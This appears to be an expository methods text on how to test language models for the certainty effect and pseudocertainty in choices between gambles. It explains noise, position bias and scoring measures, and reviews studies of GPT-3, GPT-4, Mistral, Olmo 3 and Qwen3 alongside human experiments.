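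Unequal refusal rates can produce an effect by themselves. For example, in 100 replies to each problem, a model might take the safer option 72 times, gamble 18 times and refuse 10 times in the sure problem, but take the safer option 40 times, gamble 20 times and refuse 40 times in the scaled problem. Among valid replies, the safer option's share falls from 80% to 67%. Counting every refusal as a safer choice changes the shares to 82% and 80%, which nearly removes the difference. Counting every refusal as a gamble changes them to 72% and 40%. The tester should report the refusal rate for each problem and, when it is high, the range of shares these two assumptions give.

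Changing the prompt to prevent refusals can also change a model's certainty score. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so *Instructed to Bias* put an unrelated example before the question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. With one such example, an earlier model's certainty score was 0.43, compared with 0.67 without it. Researchers who use a prompt to discourage refusals therefore have to use it in both problems and with every model they compare.

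### One problem per prompt

Putting several problems in one prompt saves money, but it lets the model compare them. The model might then make its answers agree because 25% and 20% are in the same ratio as 100% and 80%.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured how much such comparisons can matter. They asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted a curve in which the rating grows with the amount raised to a power, where a power of 1 gives a straight line. For gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, the power was 0.16 to 0.20 when each amount had its own prompt, 0.34 to 0.56 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when all the amounts were in one prompt. Doubling the prize raises the rating by 15% at a power of 0.2 and nearly doubles it at 0.98.

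These were ratings of feelings. In the choices that Marks and Vollberg collected from the same two models, the weight given to losses relative to gains did not shift by a comparable amount. It is still unknown whether joint presentation changes a certainty effect, but using separate prompts avoids the issue.

### Bias score and log-odds difference

There are two common ways to measure how usable answers shift between conditions. *Instructed to Bias* defines the bias score as a target option's share of answers in the test condition minus its share in the control condition. In a certainty test, the target is the safer option, the test condition is the problem in which that option is sure, and the control condition is the scaled problem. The log-odds difference is the same subtraction after converting each share P to log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)].

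Suppose one model takes the sure 3,000 in 90 of 100 replies and the 25% chance of 3,000 in 70 of 100.

bias score = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

log-odds difference = ln(90/10) − ln(70/30) = 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35

A second model takes the safer option in 60 of 100 replies and then in 40 of 100. Its bias score is also 0.20, but its log-odds difference is only 0.81. Moving a share from 70% to 90% takes a bigger change in a model's underlying scores than moving it from 40% to 60%.

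The bias score is easier to understand, but it can't change much when a share is near 0% or 100%, as models' shares often are. In Marks and Vollberg's choice task, five of nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Log-odds, by contrast, are infinite when every reply is the same. A common fix is to add half a reply to each count before calculating them.

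### How noise imitates the effect

Either measure can be well above zero for a chooser with no certainty effect. One example is the earlier expected-utility chooser with constant error, whose log-odds of choosing the safer option are proportional to the difference in expected utility. If it chooses the sure 3,000 in 80% of trials, its log-odds are ln(80/20), or 1.39. Dividing both probabilities of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the log-odds fall to 0.35 and the share to about 59%. The bias score is 0.21 because the error stays constant while the difference in expected utility shrinks, even though the chooser's preferences satisfy the independence axiom exactly.

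| Safer share, sure problem | Share predicted by noise alone after dividing by four | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 59% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 53% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 41% | −0.21 |

Noise of this kind pulls every share toward 50% but cannot push it past 50%, because dividing a positive number by four leaves it positive. The last row applies to models that usually gamble. Their noise would look like a reversed certainty effect and could hide a real one.

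This separates the two models that both scored 0.20. The model that started at 90% fell to 70%, but noise alone would have lowered it to 63%, so its bias score is not evidence of a certainty effect. The model that started at 60% fell to 40%, and noise alone would have lowered it only to 53%, so noise doesn't fully explain the drop. Noise doesn't fully explain the 1979 result either, if we treat the respondents as a single noisy chooser, because the share fell from 80% to 35% instead of 59%.

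The 50% rule depends on balanced ordering, because scaling the gambles shrinks the difference in utility but need not shrink the position bias. Suppose the chooser who starts at 80% also has a log-odds bias of 0.59 toward the first option, roughly the average for the larger Llama 3.1, and the tester always lists the safer option second. The log-odds of choosing the safer option are then 0.80 before scaling and −0.24 after, which correspond to shares of 69% and 44%. Noise and position bias together reverse the majority choice, even though the chooser has no certainty effect.

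Constant noise would not change choice rates between the two questions in a common-consequence pair, but the noise could differ between them if the gamble with three outcomes is harder to evaluate.

When a language model gives a one-letter answer, sampling adds randomness in just the way this account of noise describes. The account also assumes that the gap between the model's scores is proportional to the difference in utility. For Buchanan and Foster's open models, a simple utility formula explained 89 to 98% of the variation in that gap on questions chosen to make estimation precise, but only 48 to 71% on randomly drawn ones. The formula is therefore a reasonable but rough benchmark. When the model writes out its reasoning, there is less reason to expect constant noise, because the randomness can come from an arithmetic slip or a different line of argument.

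### Paired choices against paired valuations

Economists are having the same argument about people. Of 143 studies, 78% were counted as evidence for the common-ratio effect, but the count includes any study in which the share choosing the safer option fell, and noise can cause a fall. McGranaghan and four colleagues made this point in 2024 and proposed paired valuations instead. Respondents first state the sure amount they value as much as an 80% chance of 4,000. They then state how large a prize would have to be for a 25% chance of it to be as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal, and a certainty effect makes the first one lower. They found no systematic effect in their experiments, but a lot of variation between individuals.

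In their 2026 reply, Echenique and Tserenjigmid first dispute the assumed source of the noise. If the randomness is in how much a person values each prize at that moment, scaling the probabilities scales the error too, so the share of choices going to the safer gamble should not change. Any fall in that share would then count against expected utility.

They also object to average valuations. A curved function converts errors in utility into amounts of money, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. They prove that a risk-averse chooser who follows expected utility can produce any pair of average valuations, given suitable noise.

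Echenique and Tserenjigmid instead propose a stricter test of choices, which counts an effect only if the majority choice changes. By this test, 41% of the 143 studies show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse, and they conclude that the effect remains highly prevalent. But the same test finds the effect in 10% of McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments and the reverse in another 10%, which supports the claim that the effect has no systematic direction in that data.

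The gambles each study used may explain much of the gap. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser with distorted decision weights on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Its preference reversed in only 383, all with a sure amount within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Older studies mostly used gambles in that range, while McGranaghan and colleagues tested a wider range.

Choices and valuations may also differ for reasons other than noise. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from people who both chose between gambles and valued them. (O'Donoghue and Sprenger also worked on the 2024 valuation experiments.) Under the paper's assumptions about noise, choices showed more risk aversion than valuations when the options were a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble. There was no consistent difference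 when both options were two-outcome gambles. A common-ratio pair contains one comparison of each kind, so paired choices should tend to show a larger certainty effect than paired valuations from the same people. When the options were a sure amount and a three-outcome gamble, as in the first half of a common-consequence pair, valuations tended to show more risk aversion than choices.

### Getting valuations from a model

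The simplest method is to ask the model for the amount, but this is also the easiest to answer with arithmetic. A model that multiplies 0.80 by 4,000 will give 3,200 in both problems, whatever it would have chosen. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe another standard method, a price list, which is a series of choices where one amount changes from row to row. Putting the whole list in a single prompt encourages the kind of comparison that straightened the ratings in Marks and Vollberg's experiment.

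Splitting the list into separate prompts is better. The tester offers a sure amount against an 80% chance of 4,000, raising the amount from perhaps 2,400 to 3,600 in steps of 100 and presenting the two options in both orders at every step. The valuation is the amount at which the corrected log-odds cross zero. The tester then repeats this with a 25% chance of each amount against a 20% chance of 4,000. If the crossings are at 2,900 and 3,200, the certainty effect for this pair is 300.

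This procedure avoids both sides' main objections. Constant noise doesn't move the point at which a model is equally likely to choose either option, and there are no stated amounts to average. In the scaled problem, however, the log-odds change only a quarter as much for a given increase in the amount, so locating that point with the same precision takes about sixteen times as many replies.

The procedure works even at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a single answer shows only which label scores higher, so it cannot measure the size of an effect. One answer to each problem gives a bias score of −1, 0 or 1, and repeating the questions adds no information.

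Averaging over many pairs gives a figure in between, but with a different meaning. *Instructed to Bias* always took the top-scoring tokens from its instruction-tuned models, over 336 control prompts and 504 test prompts. A score of 0.20 then means that the model chose the safer option on a share of prompts 20 percentage points higher in the test set than in the control set. The score depends on how many prompts had two options that the model scored nearly equally, so a different selection of prizes could double it or erase it even if the model stayed the same.

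## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A language model's choice between a sure prize and a gamble depends heavily on its training and on whether it writes out its reasoning first. A 2023 comparison of older models suggested that instruction tuning creates or strengthens the certainty effect. Two 2026 studies found that reasoning models come close to maximising expected value, which would rule out the effect, but neither study included the matched pair of questions that could confirm its absence.

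### Certainty scores before and after tuning

The 2023 comparison, *Instructed to Bias*, covered three families of models, all now obsolete. Its 336 control prompts offered two risky options, and its 504 test prompts made the safer option certain. Prizes ranged from $2,400 to $5,000. The prompts varied three basic wordings and listed the options in every order. The scores below are bias scores with the safer option as the target.

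| Family | Model | Training | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | davinci | Base | 0.00 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | 0.24 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned, plus human feedback | 0.67 |
| T5 | T5 | Base | 0.09 |
| T5 | Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | 0.17 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 |

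"Human feedback" means people compared or rated a model's answers, and the developers then trained the model to produce the kind people preferred. Tuning raised the score significantly in the GPT-3 and Mistral families, but the rise from T5 to Flan-T5 could be due to chance. With this many prompts, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 0.10. This figure assumes that the prompts are independent, but they are variants of only three wordings.

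The two Mistral versions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in instruction tuning. OpenAI has not published exactly how its three models differ.

How much of this is a certainty effect depends on the items. The paper describes the test condition as offering the weaker option's expected value for sure, which would attract any risk-averse chooser. But its printed example is the 1979 pair, where a shift in choices is evidence against expected utility. The scores may mix these two kinds of evidence. The items also can't all be paired one to one, because one condition has 504 prompts and the other has 336.

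Davinci's score of zero is weak evidence about its attitude to certainty. In another of the paper's experiments, on choices between products, davinci picked the last option almost every time. If it did the same here, the safer option would get half the answers in both conditions, and the score would be zero regardless of the probabilities. A score that counts only the favoured option would also miss the shifts that Binz and Schulz measured in davinci on gain pairs.

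Position bias can also raise a tuned model's bias score, because the paper always took these models' top-scoring words. Suppose a model scores the sure $3,000 higher than the gamble by 1, and listing an option first adds 0.6 to its score. The model chooses the sure option in both orders. If both probabilities are then divided by four, its preference for the safer option shrinks to 0.25. This is less than 0.6, so the model chooses whichever option is listed first. The safer option's share drops from 100% to 50%, which gives a bias score of 0.50 even though the model's underlying preferences obey expected utility.

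Position bias may be enough to explain the scores of 0.24 and 0.29. With balanced orders, however, it can't produce a score above 0.50 in this way, so the 0.67 for text-davinci-003 needs another explanation.

The paper also scored only the base models by the likelihoods of fixed answers. In a small check, applying the base models' likelihood correction to tuned models made little difference. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the base models understood the task.

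The Mistral results suggest that format matters a great deal. When a few example choices unrelated to gambles came before the question, the base model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's 0.29 without examples. Such examples can hardly have taught the model to prefer the sure option. It probably had that tendency already, and the examples made it clear that the text called for a choice.

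The examples raised the base Mistral's certainty score, which weakens but doesn't refute the claim that tuning creates the effect. They also raised the tuned Mistral's score, so the gap between the two versions may persist when both get the examples. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples. Tuning could therefore still strengthen a tendency that a base model already has.

### Two results for GPT-4

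With one unrelated example in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 0.43 and GPT-4 scored 0.20, both significantly different from zero. OpenAI never made GPT-4's base version public, so nobody outside the company could check whether tuning had raised or lowered its score.

A later test seemed to find no effect in GPT-4. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave it the two 1979 pairs of problems, one common-consequence and one common-ratio. In all four problems, GPT-4 calculated both expected values and chose the option with the higher one.

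| Problem | Expected value, riskier option | Expected value, safer option | People choosing the riskier option | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-consequence, sure 2,400 | 2,409 | 2,400 | 18% | Riskier |
| Common-consequence, scaled | 825 | 816 | 83% | Riskier |
| Common-ratio, sure 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 20% | Riskier |
| Common-ratio, scaled | 800 | 750 | 65% | Riskier |

In both problems with a sure option, the model wrote that a risk-averse person might prefer the certain amount, but it chose the gamble. It made no such remark in the scaled problems. Certainty was thus a consideration in the model's text, but the arithmetic determined its choice.

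Before calling the two GPT-4 results contradictory, it helps to set the tests side by side.

| | *Instructed to Bias* | Nobandegani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version | gpt-4-0314 | gpt-4-0613 |
| Prompts | 840 | 4 |
| Text before the choice | One unrelated example | A written expected-value calculation |
| Result | Certainty score of 0.20 | Higher expected value chosen every time |

The small sample could explain the difference by itself. Suppose GPT-4 reverses on one matched pair in five, which would give a score of 0.20 if all the reversals went the same way. Two pairs picked at random would then both be consistent 64% of the time. GPT-4 may also have recalled the answers to these famous pairs.

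The calculation probably matters more. Nobandegani and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the Ellsberg paradox, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One question offers a choice between betting on red and betting on yellow, and the other between betting on "red or black" and betting on "yellow or black". Adding black to both bets should not change which is better, so someone who bets on red should also bet on "red or black".

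GPT-4 bet on red and then on "yellow or black", choosing the known chance each time, as most people do. Its reasoning included the false claim that the 60 known winning balls gave a higher chance than the alternative, which could have had anywhere from 30 to 90. When the researchers added a general principle of consistent choice to the prompt, its choices became consistent. Without that principle, GPT-4 was consistent only when it could multiply stated probabilities, so its consistency seems to have come from calculation rather than a general tendency to maximize expected utility.

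### Reasoning models and expected value

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people. The models were mostly from 2025 and included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Everyone chose within the same three pairs, framed once as gains and once as losses:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
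- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximises expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which answer without reasoning at length, and only 0.14 for people. The conversational models' choices still differed from people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human answers most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42.

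Swapping the order of the options or restating gains as losses barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. A conversational model's apparent caution about risk may therefore depend a good deal on how the question is presented.

None of this tests the certainty effect directly, because only one of the three pairs has a sure option, and no other pair offers the same payoffs with both probabilities reduced by the same factor. A choice between a 20% chance of 5,000 and a 25% chance of 3,500 would have provided that comparison.

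The pair with the sure option would also fail to reveal a moderate effect, because the gamble has an expected value of 4,000 and the sure option is worth 3,500. A chooser who weighted every uncertain prize at only nine-tenths of its probability would still value the gamble at 3,600 and take it.

Fitting prospect-theory curves to the same choices doesn't help, because these questions can't determine the models' decision weights. Two small reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, made nearly identical choices on the stated gambles, and the curves fit both almost perfectly. Yet one fit gives an 80% chance a decision weight of about 0.74, underweighting it as people tend to, while the other gives it about 0.82, slightly overweighting it. Ge and colleagues also advise caution in interpreting individual parameters.

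Ge and colleagues tested two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, one conversational and one trained for mathematics or extended reasoning. In all three cases, the reasoning version's choices were much closer to expected-value maximisation. The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

Olmo 3's developers released models from intermediate stages of training, so the stages can be compared. They include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The conversational and reasoning versions already differed after fine-tuning, and preference optimisation had no systematic effect.

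The developers built the conversational 7-billion-parameter version by further training an early thinking version. It still behaved like a conversational model, so having once learned to reason at length is apparently not enough to make a model behave like a thinking one. Either the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, or the later training erased part of what it had learned.

Other results from the study also point to calculation. In one condition, models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stated probabilities, so they had to estimate the probabilities before they could multiply them by the payoffs. All the leading models moved away from expected-value maximisation, and the conversational ones moved much further.

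Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected-value maximisation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. The prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model may have given the letter first. If so, the explanation came too late to guide the choice, and any effect came from the wording of the request.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether small open models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, satisfied the axioms of expected utility. Models that wrote out their thinking satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

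One of those axioms is independence, which a certainty effect violates, but the test of it was easy to pass. The prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, which rules out risk aversion and a preference for certainty. In the printed example, both options have a 33% chance of paying $10, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. The $30 option is plainly better, because choosing it gives up no safety. A model could pass questions like this and still reverse its preference on the 1979 pair.

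Tak and colleagues designed another of their tasks to measure risk attitudes, but it is more relevant here. Models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it, and the prompt didn't state a goal. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where their expected values were equal. Models without thinking often chose the gamble at a rate that barely changed with the difference in expected value.

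The task could have detected extra weight on certainty. A chooser who weights uncertain prizes at nine-tenths of their probability would take the gamble only if its expected value were at least 11% above the sure amount, and so would refuse gambles worth 5%, 7.5% or 10% more and accept those worth 12.5% or 15% more. Qwen3's choices did not show this delay in switching to the gamble.

This is the best evidence so far against a certainty effect in a reasoning model, but it's indirect. A preference for risk could have cancelled out a preference for certainty, and none of the probabilities was close to 100%.

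A model's written reasoning also doesn't always determine its answer. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote at length that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. An expected-value calculation in a model's reasoning is evidence about how the model chose, but to show that the calculation caused the choice, a tester would have to change the calculation and check whether the choice changes accordingly.

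The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a matched-pair certainty test on a reasoning model released in 2026.

### Preference questions and role instructions

An earlier study seemed to show that models became more human-like as they improved. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put sixteen classic psychology questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, to twelve models from the generation spanning GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.

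On the preference questions, newer and larger models gave fewer answers that the study counted as rational. Newer models also gave more human-like answers. Larger models did too, but that increase was not significant. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

None of the six questions is an Allais pair, so the study doesn't test the certainty effect. One question does include sure options. In one version, someone who has been given $1,000 chooses between a sure extra $500 and a 50% chance of an extra $1,000. In the other, someone who has been given $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions have a sure option and lead to the same final amounts, so a change of answer reflects whether the choice is framed as a gain or a loss.

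GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 replies, as most people do. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option for both the gain and the loss in all 100. The study counts this as rational, but a bias toward sure options would produce the same answers.

The expected values also tie in both cases, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer either option. This may be why GPT-4's choices resembled people's here but seemed to follow expected value on the 1979 pairs. In any case, the models had little chance to calculate first, because the reply format put the choice before the explanation.

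Prospect theory explains the certainty effect by distorted probability weights, so the question on probability weighting is the one closest to the effect. None of the four most advanced large models gave a human-like answer to it in 100 replies. GPT-4's answers were mostly rational, while Claude 3 Opus's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fitted neither the human-like nor the rational pattern. The general trend toward human-like preferences is therefore poor evidence that those models had a certainty effect.

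Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the answers with instructions. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by an average of 4.3 percentage points across the twelve models. Telling it to answer as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. Both effects are small compared with the share of human-like answers, which was often more than half.

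More detailed advice was less effective. On the three questions about prospect theory, a four-step procedure for computing expected utility did not help. Giving the model a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, including the certainty effect, with an instruction to avoid such mistakes reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but it's just as plausible that describing typical human answers made the model more likely to give them, despite the instruction to avoid them.

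Emotional roles had much larger effects in the experiments by Tak and colleagues. When the prompt told Qwen3 to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble had the higher expected value. When the prompt told it to act angry, it gambled more, including on gambles worth less than the sure amount. When the researchers induced fear by altering the model's internal activations, it became more cautious but still responded to the size of the payoffs.

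An assigned role can therefore override the expected-value rule in a reasoning model, but this does not show that a role can produce a certainty effect. A model assigned a frightened role might take the safer option in every problem, including the scaled ones, which would be extreme risk aversion with no reversal.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation of a certainty effect in a model is that the model imitates people's preference for sure things, which is common in its training text. If so, a base model should show the effect before any tuning. The base Mistral's score of 0.31 and the harm done by the summary of prospect theory both fit this explanation. The other base models' low scores fit it less well, although those models may not have understood the task.

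Preference training is another possible explanation, because people who rate answers may reward cautious ones. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback helps explain why newer models' preferences look more human, but they did not test this. The jump from 0.24 to 0.67 between the last two GPT-3 models is the best evidence for this explanation.

The rest of the evidence suggests that preference training isn't necessary for the effect, though it may amplify it in some models. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.29 after instruction tuning alone. GPT-4 was also trained with human feedback, but it scored less than half as high as text-davinci-003 in the same format. In Olmo 3, the preference-training stage made no systematic difference to choices between gambles.

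*Instructed to Bias* raises the related possibility that instruction data contain many questions and answers like those in the test. A model could then learn the human answers by imitation during tuning, as it could in pretraining, without anyone rewarding caution.

Expected-value calculation is the explanation with the strongest support, but it explains why the effect would disappear, not why it would arise. It accounts for GPT-4's four consistent answers, the gap between reasoning and conversational models, and the sharp switching point in Qwen3. It also predicts that human-like choices should return when calculation can't show which gamble is better, as they did in GPT-4's answers to the Ellsberg paradox. Similarly, Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 with thinking on strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. Reasoning models could therefore have a preference for certainty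 that usually doesn't show because they calculate expected values.

A sure option is also simpler than a gamble, because it has one outcome and needs no multiplication. This could make a large difference for a model that must answer with its next token. The nearly flat curves of the models without thinking suggest that many of them can't evaluate a gamble well. Such a model might favour a sure sum only because the sum needs no evaluation, and this would look like a certainty effect. No published experiment on language models seems to have ruled this out.

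These explanations lead to different predictions, and Olmo 3 is well suited to testing them because its intermediate versions are public. A tester could give the base model and each later stage the same freshly generated, graded series of gambles, with the same unrelated examples in every prompt. Reading the label probabilities at each stage would keep the method the same for base and tuned models. Replacing the sure 3,000 with an equal chance of 2,990 or 3,010 would test whether the sure option's simplicity affects the choice.

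| Explanation | Base model | After the preference stage | With 2,990 or 3,010 in place of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Effect present | Little change | Effect remains |
| Preference training | No effect | Effect appears | Effect remains |
| Simplicity of the sure option | Effect present | Little change | Effect disappears |

If the effect first appears after supervised fine-tuning, before the preference stage, the likely source is the example replies.

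Calculation needs a separate test, because a reasoning model will usually choose the option with the higher expected value whatever else influences it. One approach is to include the expected values in the prompt and require an immediate answer. If a conversational model's certainty effect disappears when the prompt gives expected values of 3,200 and 3,000 for the first pair of options and 800 and 750 for the second, the effect came from a failure to calculate.

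For a reasoning model, the tester can make the expected values equal so that calculating them doesn't favour either option. One problem could offer a sure 3,200 or an 80% chance of 4,000, both worth 3,200 on average, and the other a 25% chance of 3,200 or a 20% chance of 4,000, both worth 800. A risk-averse expected-utility chooser would take the safer option in both problems, and a risk-neutral one would be indifferent in both. If the model reliably takes the sure 3,200 but then prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, it has a certainty effect that was masked when it could choose by expected value.

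## Testing for pseudocertainty with multistage lotteries

Suppose a game ends with nothing 70% of the time and otherwise lets the player choose between $420 for sure and an 85% chance of $520. A player who has to choose before the game starts is choosing between a 30% chance of $420 and a 25.5% chance of $520, and shows pseudocertainty by treating the $420 as guaranteed.

The only direct evidence on whether language models show pseudocertainty is one prompt that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-3's answer fitted neither pseudocertainty nor correct multiplication of the probabilities.

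### Three versions of one problem

A proper test puts the same problem to the model in three forms, each in its own prompt.

| Version | Safer option | Riskier option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stage alone | $420 for sure | 85% chance of $520 | $420 and $442 |
| Staged | $420 for sure, after a 30% first stage | 85% chance of $520, after a 30% first stage | $126 and $132.60 |
| Reduced | 30% chance of $420 | 25.5% chance of $520 | $126 and $132.60 |

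The 25.5% comes from the reduction of compound lotteries, which *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) writes as a formula. If a lottery leads to gamble P with probability α and to gamble Q otherwise, the overall chance of a prize x is

α × P(x) + (1 − α) × Q(x)

Here α is 0.30, P is the 85% gamble and Q always pays nothing, so the chance of $520 is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.255. The paper makes this rule part of its definition of a mixture, as economists often do. Under this definition, the staged and reduced versions are the same lottery, so nobody can prefer one to the other. A theory of pseudocertainty has to treat them as different lotteries to allow such a preference.

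A test needs the staged version, the reduced version and the final stage alone. If a model answers the staged and reduced versions differently, it may be isolating the last stage or reacting to the longer text. If it gives the same answer to the staged version and the final stage alone, it may be isolating the last stage or following expected utility. The table below shows which option each kind of chooser would take, with each option named by its prize.

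| Chooser | Final stage alone | Staged | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with reduction, cautious | $420 | $420 | $420 |
| Expected utility with reduction, less cautious | $520 | $520 | $520 |
| Pseudocertainty | $420 | $420 | $520 |
| Certainty effect, but multiplies the stages out | $420 | $520 | $520 |

The staged answer is informative only if the answers to the final stage alone and to the reduced version differ. Prelec's formula, with the same setting as in the earlier ladder of gambles, suggests that they would differ here for a chooser who values money at face value. It gives an 85% chance a weight of 0.74, so in the final stage alone the riskier option is worth about $383, less than the sure $420. In the reduced version, the weights are 0.32 for the safer option and 0.29 for the riskier one, so the riskier option is worth more, about $153 against $136.

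A chooser can also reach the pseudocertainty answer without ignoring the first stage, by weighting each stage separately and multiplying the weights. The staged $420 then scores 0.32 × 420, or about $136, and the staged gamble scores 0.32 × 0.74 × 520, or about $124, so the chooser takes the $420. Someone who ignored the first stage would make the same choice, because that stage reduces both scores by the same factor.

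Random error also complicates the comparison. Suppose an expected-utility chooser with constant error picks the sure $420 in 80% of replies to the final stage alone. In the reduced version, the log-odds of choosing the $420 option shrink to 30% of their former size, so its share falls to 60%. If the chooser isolates the last stage, the share in the staged version stays at 80%. The 20-point gap between the staged and reduced versions then shows isolation, even though the chooser gives certainty no extra weight. To claim pseudocertainty, a tester must also show that the share drops between the final stage alone and the reduced version by more than noise can explain, for example to below 50%.

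One way to summarise the three answers is to measure how far the staged answer lies along the path from the reduced version to the final stage:

isolation index = (staged − reduced) ÷ (final stage − reduced)

Each term is the log-odds of choosing the safer option. An index of 0 means the chooser multiplied the probabilities of the stages together, and an index of 1 means the first stage did not affect the choice. The participants in the 1981 experiment had an index of about 0.86. The index is useless when the final-stage and reduced answers are nearly equal, because the denominator is close to zero.

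A model whose choices barely depend on the gambles can also give similar answers to all three versions, as could many of the models that answered without thinking first in Tak and colleagues' tests. This is another reason to include questions with one plainly better option.

### GPT-3's staged answer

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article included a two-stage version of the question about 3,000 and 4,000, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where the choice applies. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 this version with the amounts in dollars. The table compares its answer with the answers to the one-stage questions discussed earlier.

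| Version | People choosing the riskier option | GPT-3's probability of the riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage alone | 20% | 0.280 |
| Staged | 22% | 0.668 |
| Reduced | 65% | 0.223 |

In the staged problem, 78% of people took the sure 3,000, almost the same share as when they were given the final stage alone. GPT-3 preferred the gamble by two to one in the staged version, but preferred the safer option by more than two to one in the other two versions.

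Binz and Schulz scored this problem by subtracting the log-odds of the riskier option in the staged version from its log-odds in the reduced version. The result is about +1.88 for the 1979 respondents and −1.94 for GPT-3. Ignoring the first stage in some replies and multiplying correctly in the rest can't explain GPT-3's score. That mixture would have put its probability of choosing the riskier option in the staged version between 0.223 and 0.280.

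The wording is a more likely cause. The two options are identical in the staged prompt and the final-stage prompt, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. The staged prompt opens by asking GPT-3 to imagine a game with two levels. It also asks what GPT-3 would choose in the second level, whereas the other prompts ask which option it prefers. If anything, a question about the second level should encourage a chooser to consider that level in isolation.

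The word "game" may have mattered more than the 25% chance of reaching the second stage. The preprint lists ten problems about gains, and GPT-3 favoured the gamble only in the two that mention playing a game: this one and a choice between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000. In a separate learning task in the Binz and Schulz journal article, GPT-3 became more averse to risk when the story changed from a casino to an investment. Two problems can't establish that the word caused the result, but they are a good reason to add a control. The tester can keep the opening and the question but raise the chance of reaching the second stage to 100%. If the model still gambles, it is responding to the story, since the first stage no longer carries any risk.

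The journal article reports that GPT-3 did not show an isolation effect, which is correct under its scoring because only shifts in the same direction as people's count. But the article defines the effect as a change in preference that depends on how an option "is structured sequentially", and GPT-3's preference changed a great deal. A reader could easily take the result to mean that presenting the gamble in stages made no difference.

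The contrasts listed in the preprint compare the staged version with the reduced one, but not with the final stage alone. The journal article adds checks with different prompts, but the checks for gambles used 2,500 problems from the large random set, not this problem. In those checks, GPT-3 chose better when the prompt was phrased as a question than as an instruction, which is another reason to keep the question identical across versions.

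GPT-3 sometimes considered how it had reached a second stage. In another of the experiments, it chose between two spaceships, each of which reached its intended planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30%, and then traded with an alien for treasure. After finding treasure on a planet it had reached by the unlikely route, GPT-3 became less likely to take the same spaceship again. That makes sense only for a chooser who considers where each ship usually goes. However, the task involved learning from repeated feedback, so it is weak evidence about how GPT-3 handled stated probabilities.

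### What later studies suggest

Nobody appears to have repeated the staged test on a later model, although a little-known study may exist. Buchanan and Foster checked six requirements, but reduction was not one of them. *STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic rationality, tests independence over lotteries by checking whether a preference between two lotteries stays the same when a third is added. A model can pass this test without multiplying probabilities across stages.

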